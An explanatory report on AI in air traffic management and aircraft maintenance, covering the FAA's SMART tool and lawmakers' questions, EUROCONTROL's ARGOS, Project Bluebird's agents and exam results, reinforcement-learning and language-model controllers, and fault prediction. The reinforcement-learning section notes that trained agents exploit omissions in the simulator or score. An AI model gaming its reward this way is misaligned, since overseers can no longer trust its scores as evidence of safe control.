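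Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, gave Hurt a plausible explanation for the savings. The older system would often rule out a route because of weather when SMART's better data show that aircraft can use it. If so, much of the benefit may come from more accurate capacity estimates. The FAA could test this by comparing SMART's forecasts with the actual weather and traffic.

### Questions about testing and training

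In a letter dated 9 October and published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. They also warned that automation bias gets worse when people are overworked.

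They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped or shortened any steps to meet the September date, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They wanted to know what training staff had received, how much weight staff should give a recommendation, and whether controllers can override one after their managers have accepted it. They also asked whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides. Without such a record, nobody can work out how many of SMART's errors the reviewers catch.

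The lawmakers also cited a White House budget office memorandum that classifies AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, have an independent reviewer examine its likely effects, and train its operators. The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer, which could support an argument that the memorandum doesn't apply, so the lawmakers asked the agency for its decision in writing.

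The administration's public replies were mostly about who controls the aircraft. Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026). The Department of Transportation added that SMART does not actively manage aircraft in flight. Both replies addressed a fear that software will steer aircraft, but the lawmakers had asked how good the advice is and how well prepared the people receiving it are. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with Bedford had eased some worries about the tool, but Beyer still signed the letter a week later.

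Another group, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. They worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Hallucination usually means a language model inventing facts. A forecasting system is more likely to produce a wrong number, such as 38 flights for a sector that will receive 46, which can be harder to notice than an invented fact.

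Consultation and jobs both matter to the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. The October letter asked whether the FAA had consulted the union before the launch, and whether it had met its legal obligations to notify and bargain with employees' representatives. Hurt reports that some labour unions remain wary and insist that the modernisation must not cut human jobs. Staffing also affects safety. If a facility cut posts because traffic had become smoother, it would have fewer people available when a forecast failed.

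The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days around Washington before deploying it nationwide. The FAA announced the national extension on day 50. According to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They had still received no "substantive information" showing that the FAA had validated SMART properly, and they asked about reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They requested an answer by 30 November. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide grounding of flights on 13 November.

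The lawmakers asked for documents that the FAA should already have if it followed its normal procedures, so the delay in producing them is hard to excuse. Still, none of this shows that SMART is unsafe, since an agency can test a system well without explaining it clearly.

### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Air Space Intelligence developed its approach with airlines. Alaska Airlines began using the company's Flyways software in 2021. Flyways combines data on traffic, wind and weather, predicts conditions along a route and suggests alternatives to a dispatcher, who can try out different ideas before choosing one. Bret Peyton, the airline's head of network operations control, says in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) that the software doesn't decide the route. Dispatchers were sceptical at first, and Peyton says that quick results persuaded them.

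Alaska credits Flyways with cutting its flying time by tens of thousands of hours and its fuel use by about a million gallons a year. These figures don't fit together well. If both are annual and the airline saves even 20,000 hours, it saves only 50 gallons per hour, while the FAA's SMART figures imply about 480. The mismatch would shrink if the hours were a total since 2021. Like the FAA's figures, Alaska's lack a comparison group, so they can't be compared with what its dispatchers would have chosen unaided.

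A good record at one airline is also weak evidence of how SMART will perform. Alaska's dispatchers choose routes for their own flights, and the airline gets the savings. With SMART, a reroute may save fuel for an airline while adding work for controllers in another region. An uncrowded route also stops being useful if every airline's software chooses it. A national system can account for this if it predicts how all the airlines will respond.

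Delta and United also work with Air Space Intelligence. If the company's software shares forecasting methods with SMART, both systems could make the same mistake about a storm, so the software wouldn't give dispatchers an independent check on SMART's reroutes.

### Machine learning in European flow management

European flow management gives some of its software a stronger role, although the software with the most authority follows fixed rules rather than using AI. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, manages flows for most of the continent from Brussels. When a control centre expects a sector to be overloaded, its flow managers can ask for a limit on the number of flights entering it each hour. The fixed-rule software then gives each affected flight a take-off time, broadly in the order the flights would have reached the sector. The aircraft must take off between five minutes before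 that time and ten minutes after it. Airlines can ask for a better time or swap times between flights, but the assigned time stands unless somebody changes it.

Machine learning is used earlier, at the forecasting stage. EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht has used neural networks, trained on past flights, to predict the routes aircraft will actually fly, which often differ from their flight plans, partly because controllers grant shortcuts. ISOBAR, a European research project, used AI both to forecast how storms would reduce capacity and to suggest how flow managers should respond.

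A traffic forecast can determine whether flights are delayed, even though it has no formal authority. Suppose a sector can take 40 flights an hour. If the flight plans show 39, the flow manager does nothing. If a neural network predicts 43, the manager will probably ask for a limit, and the slot program then delays dozens of flights. The manager makes the decision but has no practical way to recount the flights by hand.

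SMART makes the recommendation itself, but people have to approve each step before anything changes. European slots take effect by default, which makes them more powerful than SMART's recommendations, but airlines can predict them better because the allocation rules are fixed and public.

### The choices left to controllers

A controller can turn aircraft, change their heights, slow them down or put them in holding patterns, but can't return a flight to the gate or restore a departure time that a planner changed three hours earlier. Flow management has always limited controllers in this way, usually for their benefit, because they have more time to think about each flight when a sector has 38 an hour than when it has 48.

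Better forecasts could take away some of that benefit. Suppose a sector can handle 40 flights an hour and the forecast may be off by up to six. A cautious planner would schedule 34. If better software cuts the possible error to two, the planner can schedule 38 with the same confidence of staying within the limit. Four more flights get through each hour, but the controllers' usual spare capacity falls from six flights to two. If a pilot then reports a medical emergency, or an unforecast storm appears, the controllers have less room to move other aircraft out of the way.

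Whether SMART widens or narrows controllers' choices therefore depends on how planners use the capacity it finds. Bedford says it will reduce congestion and ease controllers' workload, which it could do if planners leave some of that capacity unused. But the FAA also promises in its fact sheet to maximise use of existing airspace and make room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis, and capacity filled with those flights can't also be left unused. The FAA could settle much of the question by publishing how close each sector runs to its limit, hour by hour, before and after SMART.

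## Keeping aircraft apart with conflict tools and AI agents

Planning software such as SMART can limit how many flights reach a sector, but the sector's controller still has to keep them apart. The controller watches the aircraft on radar, sends pilots clearances, and agrees with neighbouring sectors on the height at which each flight will cross the boundary. Many controllers have software that warns them of conflicts, but software that would also choose and send the instructions is still at the prototype stage.

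### Predicting a conflict

Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, any of which could come into conflict. A controller can dismiss most of them at a glance, because the aircraft are at different heights or flying away from each other. A computer can check every pair each time the radar picture refreshes, which is every six seconds in the UK.

The simplest check assumes that neither aircraft will turn or change speed. Let **r** be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and **v** its relative velocity. After a time *t* the relative position is **r** + **v***t*, and the distance between the aircraft is smallest when

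*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

The dot product **r** · **v** is the product of the two east-west components plus the product of the two north-south components. If *t* is negative, the aircraft have already passed their closest point and are moving apart.

Suppose aircraft A is flying east at 480 knots. Aircraft B is at the same height, 40 nautical miles east and 36 miles south of A, and is flying north at 480 knots. Then **r** = (40, −36) and **v** = (−480, 480). The dot product is −19,200 − 17,280 = −36,480, and |**v**|² is 460,800, so *t* is 0.079 hours, or 4.75 minutes. By then B is 2 miles east and 2 miles north of A, so they are 2.8 miles apart. The minimum is 5 miles, so this is a conflict. The aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart for 44 seconds, starting about 4 minutes 23 seconds from now.

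If A turns right by ten degrees immediately, it will pass behind B with 7.5 miles between them. If the controller waits until two minutes before the closest approach, the same turn leaves only 4.8 miles. Acting early therefore allows smaller turns, but it relies on a longer prediction, which is more likely to be wrong.

Wind is one reason, because it changes an aircraft's speed over the ground. An error of 10 knots in that speed puts the aircraft's predicted position out by 0.8 nautical miles after 4.75 minutes, and by 3.3 after 20 minutes. Karp and Iannotta point out in the magazine *Aerospace America* that controllers don't know the exact strength of the wind, how fast a pilot will climb or descend, or what cruising speed the aircraft will reach.

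Height is often harder to predict than horizontal position. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, compared predictions with a week of real flights from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the industry's standard performance model misjudged the rate of descent by an average of 1,009 feet per minute. At that rate, the error in predicted height would reach 1,000 feet, the minimum vertical separation, in about a minute. The researchers' own model, trained on local flights, reduced the average error to 566 feet per minute, which would still add up to 1,000 feet in less than two minutes.

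Designers can allow for these errors by requiring more separation the further ahead a system predicts. ARGOS, a prototype at EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, has to keep aircraft 5 miles apart at the present moment, 6 miles apart in its predictions for one minute ahead, and 8 miles apart in those for eight minutes ahead, according to Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*. The extra 3 miles cover an error of about 22 knots in relative speed over the eight minutes. But a wider margin also flags more pairs of aircraft that would have passed safely.

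### Detecting, proposing and instructing

The most advanced tools that British controllers use, iFACTS and iTEC, predict each aircraft's path and help the controller find pairs that may come too close. The controller can also enter a possible clearance and see its predicted effect before issuing it. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* that these tools never suggest a clearance and that the controller is responsible for every decision.

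Proposing solutions is harder. In the example, a tool must check that A can turn right without meeting a third aircraft, leaving the sector or missing its agreed exit point. It can propose one solution or show the whole "solution space", the set of options that avoid a conflict. *Solution space path planning*, a 2026 paper, describes a path-planning algorithm of this kind for en-route controllers. SESAR JU expects controllers at its lowest level of automation above zero to choose from such a display.

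A system that issues instructions must also confirm that the pilot has complied, detect when the plan is failing and replace it in time. It needs to be more reliable than the other tools because there may be nobody checking for its mistakes. If a detection tool misses the conflict between A and B, the controller may still see it on the radar, but if an automatic controller misses it at night with nobody watching, the remaining protection is the aircraft's collision avoidance equipment.

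European planners expect this to take decades. Under SESAR JU's roadmap, European air traffic management will still be at level 0 in 2030, apart from some machine learning in supporting tools. By 2035 it should reach level 2, at which the controller still has the final say. Level 4, at which the system runs by itself, is planned for 2045, and only for certain phases of flight.

### ARGOS and simple traffic

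The Maastricht centre wants to fully automate control of some of its traffic before software can handle all of it. The centre controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. It handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). *EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays* (Orban, 2026) reports 842,259 flights from May to September 2026, or about 5,500 a day.

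According to EUROCONTROL's 2023 *ARGOS Factsheet*, the finished system would show controllers the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself.

Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, argues that automating more and more functions everywhere inevitably leads to a stage where software makes most of the decisions and people monitor it. Maastricht chose instead to automate simple traffic completely and then gradually widen the range of traffic that counts as simple. Controllers would handle the complex traffic, with software helping them make and carry out decisions. Experiments on automation bias support this reasoning, since people are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right.

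In simple traffic, ARGOS would try to send each aircraft straight to its exit point, let it climb as early as possible and keep it high for as long as possible. It would send clearances to the cockpit by data link, then compare them with the height the pilots have selected and the planned route the aircraft reports. Hendrickx also describes machine-learned models that predict speeds and climb rates from the aircraft type, the airline, the airports and the temperature. The methods for finding solutions are hand-built heuristics, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

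The plan depends on sorting traffic correctly into simple and complex. Six aircraft crossing a sector at three in the morning are simple traffic until one pilot asks to go around a storm and another reports a sick passenger. If ARGOS treats simple traffic as complex, a controller does some unnecessary work, but if it treats complex traffic as simple, it may face a situation it can't handle before any controller is paying attention. The designers should therefore accept many errors of the first kind to avoid a few of the second, though this would leave less traffic for ARGOS to handle alone.

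ARGOS was probably still a prototype in late 2026. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues describe it as "not yet in operation", but their source is the 2023 factsheet. EUROCONTROL does not appear to have announced an operational launch since then.

### Bluebird's copy of London airspace

Much more is public about Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Bluebird develops AI agents, which here means programs that choose clearances for aircraft. The UK's engineering research council contributed £3 million over five years, according to CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*.

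The agents work in a digital twin, a computer model that uses data from the real system it represents. Bluebird's twin covers the en-route airspace of the London Area Control Centre, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. This airspace has 32 basic sectors, which supervisors combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. The data cover more than 20 million flights since 2016 and include radar positions about every six seconds and the clearances controllers gave.

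A user can assign one or more sectors to an agent. Aircraft outside those sectors repeat their recorded flights, but once an aircraft enters one of them, the digital twin simulates its response to the agent's clearances. Simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand a clearance. The agent receives only a wind forecast, not the "true" wind that moves the simulated aircraft.

The twin also varies how aircraft perform. Two Boeing 737s with the same clearance may climb at different rates, because the twin draws their thrust, drag and speed from patterns in past flights. Without this variation, an agent could learn to rely on every climb going exactly as predicted. The simulated and real distributions of the time a 737-800 takes to reach the bottom of its descent differed by about 32 seconds on one standard measure.

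This is good evidence that the twin produces realistic descents for a common aircraft, but weaker evidence about unusual days. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission to future work. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) say that the twin includes only a simplified version of the busier airspace around London's airports, and they do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use.

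### Hawk and Falcon take the trainees' exam

Bluebird had built five mature agents by early 2026, and Carvell, Thomas and colleagues report exam results for two of them. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, talking to instructors and studying training material. Some of these rules keep aircraft apart, while others shorten their routes and reduce the time they spend below cruising height.

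Falcon treats control as an optimisation problem, searching for plans that are safe, meet the required exit conditions and waste as little distance as possible. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, tries many variations, and uses the better ones to guide the next round.

Neither of these designs learns to control traffic from examples, so they are AI only in a broad sense. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between EASA's levels 2 and 3, but EASA's 2024 levels cover only systems with a machine-learned component.

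The researchers judged the agents with an exam adapted from one that NATS gives trainee controllers at the end of a five-month basic course. The course is set in a fictional sector called Medway. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises before the exam, and the agents' developers could use the same exercises as often as they liked.

The exam consists of three 30-minute exercises that the candidates have not seen before. Instructors watch each run, write a detailed report and grade every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considers the reports as a whole and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory rating in every competency. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can forgive an isolated slip but fail a candidate for a repeated flaw in technique.

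Human trainees must also show competence in communication and "human factors", such as recovering from mistakes. The researchers did not assess the agents on either. The agents sent clearances through software instead of speaking to pilots.

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Controlling | Planning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
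| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

Coordination covers the agreements between sectors, mainly whether aircraft leave at the agreed height. Falcon did well because its developers had required every plan to meet the exit conditions. Hawk missed some exit heights in January, so its developers changed its rules to give exit heights more priority. They also made it look for conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft left at the right height, and the assessor found evidence of forward planning.

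The instructors' reports made these changes possible, because a total score would not have shown the developers what to fix. The reports may also make the August result look better than it is, because they gave the developers detailed criticism of Hawk's January runs. If the second exam used the same three exercises, those exercises were no longer a fully hidden test.

The grading seems reasonably consistent. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and it was about the same for agents and humans.

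Pepper and colleagues write that the August result put Hawk close to a passing grade. That is fair judging by the number of competencies it passed, but Hawk failed the most important one. The exam also comes early in a controller's training, and those who pass must still complete more advanced training before controlling real aircraft without an instructor.

### Having separation and ensuring it

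No aircraft came closer than the minimum separation in Falcon's exam, and the assessor commented that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. The assessor still marked Hawk down for six failures to ensure separation and for one unsafe clearance, which Hawk followed with corrective headings.

Aircraft are separated if they are far enough apart. A controller ensures separation by giving clearances that will keep them far enough apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or nobody can issue another instruction.

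In another version of the example, aircraft A is cruising at 35,000 feet and B is climbing from 31,000 to 37,000. They will come within 5 miles of each other after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, so B must reach 36,000 feet by then. Using a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, a program predicts that B will get there with a minute to spare, and clears it to 37,000. If B climbs at only 1,000 feet per minute, it will be less than 400 feet above A when they come within 5 miles of each other.

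A careful controller would clear B to 34,000 feet, wait until the two aircraft have passed, and then let it climb further. Separation then doesn't depend on B's rate of climb, and the aircraft stay apart even if the radio fails. This requires an extra instruction and keeps B below its best height for perhaps a minute or two. The controller could also turn one aircraft so that they stay more than 5 miles apart, whatever their heights.

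If B climbs as predicted, neither method leads to a loss of separation, so a short test that only counts losses will usually score them the same. Suppose each of Hawk's six failures had a 1% chance of leading to a loss. There would still be a 94% chance of seeing no loss in the exam, yet six such failures every 90 minutes would cause a loss about once every 25 hours in a single sector. The 1% is only an illustration, and exam traffic contains more conflicts than a normal shift, but 90 minutes without a loss is still weak evidence of safety.

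Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, addresses this directly. The 2026 paper *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes how Mallard simulates its plans under different conditions and also projects each one 15 minutes ahead, assuming that no further instructions will get through. A plan that relies on stopping B's climb later would fail this test. Mallard had not yet taken the trainees' exam when Carvell, Thomas and colleagues reported their results.

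### Agents that learn by trial and error

Hawk's developers had to write down what good controlling looks like. Reinforcement learning could avoid some of this work. An agent controls simulated traffic, is scored on the results and gradually adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. It may find solutions that no expert would have suggested, but it will also exploit any omissions in the simulator or the score.

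Researchers have left out much of the real task. An influential early system by Brittain and Wei could only speed aircraft up, slow them down or leave them alone, and all the aircraft flew at one height. Other systems allowed turns but not climbs. In their review of this work, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues also criticise a more realistic system because its safety score penalised only actual losses of separation. Training an agent on that score gives it no extra reward for choosing the careful clearance to 34,000 feet.

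Their own agent shows that even a small version of the task is hard. In its collision avoidance test, it controlled two Boeing 757s at the same height in an artificial sector and could turn either one ten degrees left or right. A real controller can choose from well over 100 instructions for each aircraft.

The researchers first had to reduce the number of instructions the agent gave. In a simpler task, where aircraft followed routes without having to avoid other traffic, an early version gave an average of 113 instructions in 30 minutes to steer two aircraft. A penalty for frequent instructions cut this to 14.5. The researchers then combined repeated turns, so that seven instructions to turn right 10 degrees became one to turn right 70 degrees, which cut the average to 7.2.

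When the agent also had to keep the aircraft apart, it lost separation once in 100 test runs. A version that chose directly among larger turns lost separation nine times. The result supports training with a few simple actions and combining them later, but one loss in 100 half-hour runs with two aircraft is far too many for real traffic. The better agent gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds. A controller with a dozen aircraft could not work that way, because the radio channel would be full.

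Other systems use many agents, each controlling one aircraft. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) reports almost no near mid-air collisions for one such system, designed for future traffic such as air taxis. Aircraft still spent some time in loss of separation, though, which occurs at a much greater distance than a near mid-air collision. The system kept aircraft apart by changing their speeds, and the paper leaves turns and climbs for future research.

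### Language models in the controller's seat

Large language models have a different weakness. They have learned how controllers talk but may not track where the aircraft are. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a real conversation from a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The models were given the pilot's side and had to supply the controller's 36 replies.

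GPT-5.5, which was not one of the nine, graded a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns correctly and for being concise, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. The researchers had selected the replies that most resembled the real controller's, so a random sample would probably have scored lower.

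A human expert graded 180 of the same replies more generously, giving an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, so the two sets are not independent, but correctness scored lowest in both. Ghazanfari and colleagues consider this pattern dangerous because fluent speech makes a listener less likely to check the content.

More detailed instructions did not help. With the longest prompt, some models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each of these replies became part of the conversation and made another more likely. In one case, a model failed to end radar service and send the pilot to the next controller's frequency. It gave the correct reply when the researchers replaced its earlier answers with the real controller's.

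The test is weak evidence of how well a language model could separate aircraft with the necessary data. The models had no radar picture, live weather or information about other traffic, so they often lacked what they needed to give the right answer. The simulated pilot also never questioned strange instructions, whereas a real pilot would. Stronger models have appeared since, but no model can determine an unseen aircraft's position from a radio conversation. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models outside the control loop and using them for jobs such as drafting routine messages and supporting training.

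A safer way to use language models is to have ordinary conflict software calculate the solutions and the model only filter or rank them. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes several systems that work this way, although the model trained in the paper makes decisions for small drones itself. In these systems, a controller can give an instruction in plain language, such as "avoid turning the heavy aircraft". If the model misinterprets it, the controller gets a less suitable solution, but still one that the conflict software has checked.

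### The live trial planned for 2026

Bluebird originally aimed to build the world's first AI system to control airspace in live trials. The team later planned a more cautious trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive live data about real flights but would instruct only copies of those aircraft in the digital twin. Karp and Iannotta report that researchers would then compare its performance with that of the human controllers on duty. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect a real flight.

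The team has already run a similar test with recorded traffic, in which an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled flights in the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but it is a partner in the project.

There is no public evidence that the live trial had taken place by early December 2026. Keane and colleagues wrote that the twin's ability to take live data was still in development, although Pepper and colleagues describe a live feed as part of the system. In June, NATS showed Bluebird to other European air traffic control providers at its research laboratory, but did not mention a live trial in its account of the event (NATS, 2026). NATS had already used a platform based on the twin to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026).

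Even a successful live trial would leave much untested. Once the agent gives an instruction that the human controller doesn't, the simulated aircraft stops matching the real one, and the result depends on how accurately the twin predicts what the aircraft would have done. The trial could still show whether an agent can handle the variety of real traffic, particularly if controllers reviewed its clearances for failures to ensure separation as well as for actual losses of separation.

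### Work that would stay with controllers

In *Project Bluebird*, NATS now describes a modest role for the agents, which could in future help controllers and potentially advise them. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that the team would first find out how independently an agent could work, then look for uses that could realistically come sooner, because approving an automatic controller would take a very long time.

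The tasks left out of the exam give a good idea of what the agents can't yet do. They are listening to a pilot repeat a clearance and correcting any mistake, identifying an aircraft that arrives from another control unit, handling aircraft without a working transponder, and solving a conflict by negotiating with a neighbouring sector. Software may take over some of this work. If clearances go by data link, for example, a computer can check the reply. Negotiation is harder to automate, because the neighbouring controller may have reasons that are not in the data.

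Maastricht would give simple traffic to the automation, while at SESAR JU's level 3 the controller chooses which aircraft the automation will guide. In either case, an aircraft guided by the automation may come into conflict with one guided by a controller. Unless a rule settles whether the controller or the automation will act, both may turn their aircraft, or each may wait for the other.

Hendrickx argues that giving machines the routine work would make controllers less bored and stressed, and give them more time for difficult problems and simulator training. This is reasonable, but routine work also keeps controllers in practice and familiar with the traffic. Hendrickx notes that when traffic collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic, controllers at Maastricht found the work boring, and the centre used high-intensity training to maintain their competence. Controllers would need similar training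 if the night shift were automated.

SESAR JU also expects controllers to cover wider areas and to qualify on the system they operate instead of on particular sectors. This would make staffing more flexible. But a controller who has worked one sector for years knows where storms usually build and which climbs tend to be slow, and that knowledge is most useful when the software's predictions are wrong.

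Hendrickx lists "less stress but more traffic" among the benefits of ARGOS. Suppose a controller can safely manage 15 aircraft. If automation handled ten simple flights, the sector might accept another 12 that need the controller's attention, for a total of 22. If the automation then stopped, the controller would have seven more aircraft than they could safely manage.

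## Predicting faults and deciding on repairs

An airline often has days or weeks to act on a maintenance warning, whereas a controller has minutes to act on a conflict warning. In that time, engineers can compare the warning with other data, test the part or ask the manufacturer. The software usually has little control over repairs because someone has to order the work, but it has much more control when an airline relies on its predictions to decide which inspections to skip.

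Predicting faults is attractive mainly because it can cut costs. Lehmann (2026), of the German Aerospace Centre, estimates that maintenance makes up about 10–15% of an aircraft's direct operating costs, and that engines account for up to 40% of that. Airlines replace many parts after a fixed number of hours or flights. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a paper on combat aircraft engines, criticises this practice because it discards expensive parts that still have useful life.

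### From a torn seal to a signed release

Jet engines supply hot compressed air, called bleed air, to the cabin and other systems. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one valve controls the cooling air that keeps bleed air below 390 degrees Fahrenheit. If a seal in the valve tears, a maintenance light eventually comes on and may delay the next flight. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by Sindewald, Latini and Rice of Boeing, describes how the company, which sells predictive maintenance services, built an alert for this fault.

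Sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the bleed air and the position of the valve. A recorder stores the readings about once a second, and the aircraft transmits them after landing. The resulting file is so large that sending and processing it takes one or two days. Boeing later built a second version that runs on the aircraft and can send its alert during the flight.

A program then looks for anomalies, which are readings that a healthy valve would not produce in the same conditions. Other programs estimate a part's remaining useful life, the time or number of flights before it fails or must be replaced. Both kinds of program send an alert when their result crosses a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold largely determines how many false alarms the airline receives.

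An engineer at the airline reviews the alert and accepts or rejects it. If nobody responds, the alert expires. If the engineer accepts it, planners issue a work order for a night when the aircraft will be somewhere with a spare valve and a free technician, and they can postpone the work if either is missing. The technician can test the old valve and leave it in place if it works. The certifying engineer then signs the release to service or refuses to.

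People can therefore stop the process at every step after the alert, but only the certifying engineer's refusal keeps the aircraft on the ground. The other refusals just stop the repair, so if the reviewing engineer wrongly rejects an alert, the aircraft keeps flying with a torn seal until the light comes on.

### Three ways to predict a failure

A physical model calculates wear from its known causes. Suppose a crack is 2.5 millimetres long, grows by 1% per flight and becomes unacceptable at 10 millimetres. It will reach that length in about 140 flights, or only 93 if it actually grows by 1.5% per flight. Physical models need few examples of failure, but engineers must understand the mechanism and know its rate fairly accurately.

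A statistical survival model uses the ages at which similar parts failed. One common form, the Weibull distribution, gives the share of parts that survive at least *t* flights as

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*)

Here *η* sets the typical lifetime, and *β* determines how quickly the risk rises with age. The probability that a part of age *t* fails within the next *n* flights is 1 − *S*(*t* + *n*)/*S*(*t*). If *η* is 5,000 flights and *β* is 3, a valve has a 1.0% chance of failing in the next 100 flights after it has flown 2,000, and a 3.9% chance after 4,000. In this simple form, the model gives the same probability for every valve of the same age, whatever its sensors show.

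Machine-learned models find patterns in past sensor readings. Some learn from labelled examples of healthy and failing parts. Others learn only what normal flights look like and flag deviations. Researchers also combine methods, as the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) does in its *MRO Analytics and Prediction* programme.

All three approaches have too few failures to work from. Manufacturers design parts to fail rarely, and airlines replace many before they fail. Successful prediction makes the shortage worse, because nobody finds out how long a part removed early would have lasted. Redesigns also make old records less useful. For example, the supplier of the 737 MAX valve has fixed the seal problem, and airlines now want an alert for the new version, but engineers do not yet clearly understand how that version fails.

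Many researchers therefore use simulated engines. In *CruiseBench*, Cheng and Miao (2026) reviewed 15 studies based on one popular set of simulations and found that their results were not directly comparable. For example, one study used every sensor reading, while another used one in 1,000. In Cheng and Miao's standardised test, the best model's predictions of how many flights an engine had left were typically off by about 3.5 flights. But they capped the correct answer at 28 to 43 flights, depending on the dataset, so an engine with 80 flights left counted as having no more than 43. Such caps are common because sensors show little wear early in an engine's life. The result therefore describes accuracy near the end of a simulated engine's life and is weak evidence about planning months ahead.

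### When to replace a part early

Suppose a planned replacement costs *C*, a failure in service costs *F*, and the part has a probability *p* of failing if the airline leaves it in place. The expected cost of waiting is *pF*, so early replacement is cheaper when

*p* > *C*/*F*

Suppose a planned replacement costs $20,000 and a failure costs $250,000, including cancelled flights, hotel rooms and an urgent spare. Replacing the part early then costs the airline less on average if the probability of failure is above 8%.

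This rule assumes that the airline saves the whole $20,000 if it leaves the part in place and the part doesn't fail. That is reasonable if the alert may be false and a healthy part would stay in service for years. If the part is definitely worn, the airline will soon have to replace it anyway, so waiting saves much less. Suppose such parts normally last 2,000 flights. Getting another 100 flights from the part is worth about $1,000, while a failure would cost $230,000 more than a planned replacement. The airline should then replace the part if its chance of failing in those 100 flights is above roughly 0.4%.

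In practice, people seem to wait for much stronger evidence. Suresh Narayanan, who runs the repair company Jets MRO, told the US business aviation association NBAA that action typically follows when a model predicts a 70–80% probability of failure within a set period, or when other signs of deterioration appear. With the costs above, leaving the part in place at a 75% probability of failure means accepting an expected loss of $187,500 to avoid spending $20,000. Waiting could still make sense for parts whose failure costs little more than a planned replacement, or if engineers have learned that the model overstates the probability of failure.

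The rule cannot replace mandatory safety limits. Manufacturers set a maximum life for certain parts, such as the spinning discs inside an engine, and airlines must replace them when they reach it, even if they seem sound. A disc that breaks can throw fragments through the cabin and injure passengers, who never agreed to an 8% risk.

Putting a higher price on the accident doesn't solve the problem. If the accident were valued at $1 billion, the threshold would be one in 50,000. Engineers would need to see about 150,000 comparable cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below that level, and a model trained on a few dozen faults can't provide that evidence.

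### Results from airlines and researchers

In *Pneuma*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the first large public test based on airliners in normal service. The researchers, from two Beijing universities and China Southern Airlines, collected data from 71,451 flights by four types of Airbus and Boeing aircraft. They used maintenance records to identify nine combinations of aircraft and fault, all in systems that supply bleed or cabin air. In the test, models had to distinguish the last 100 flights before a fault from flights far from any fault.

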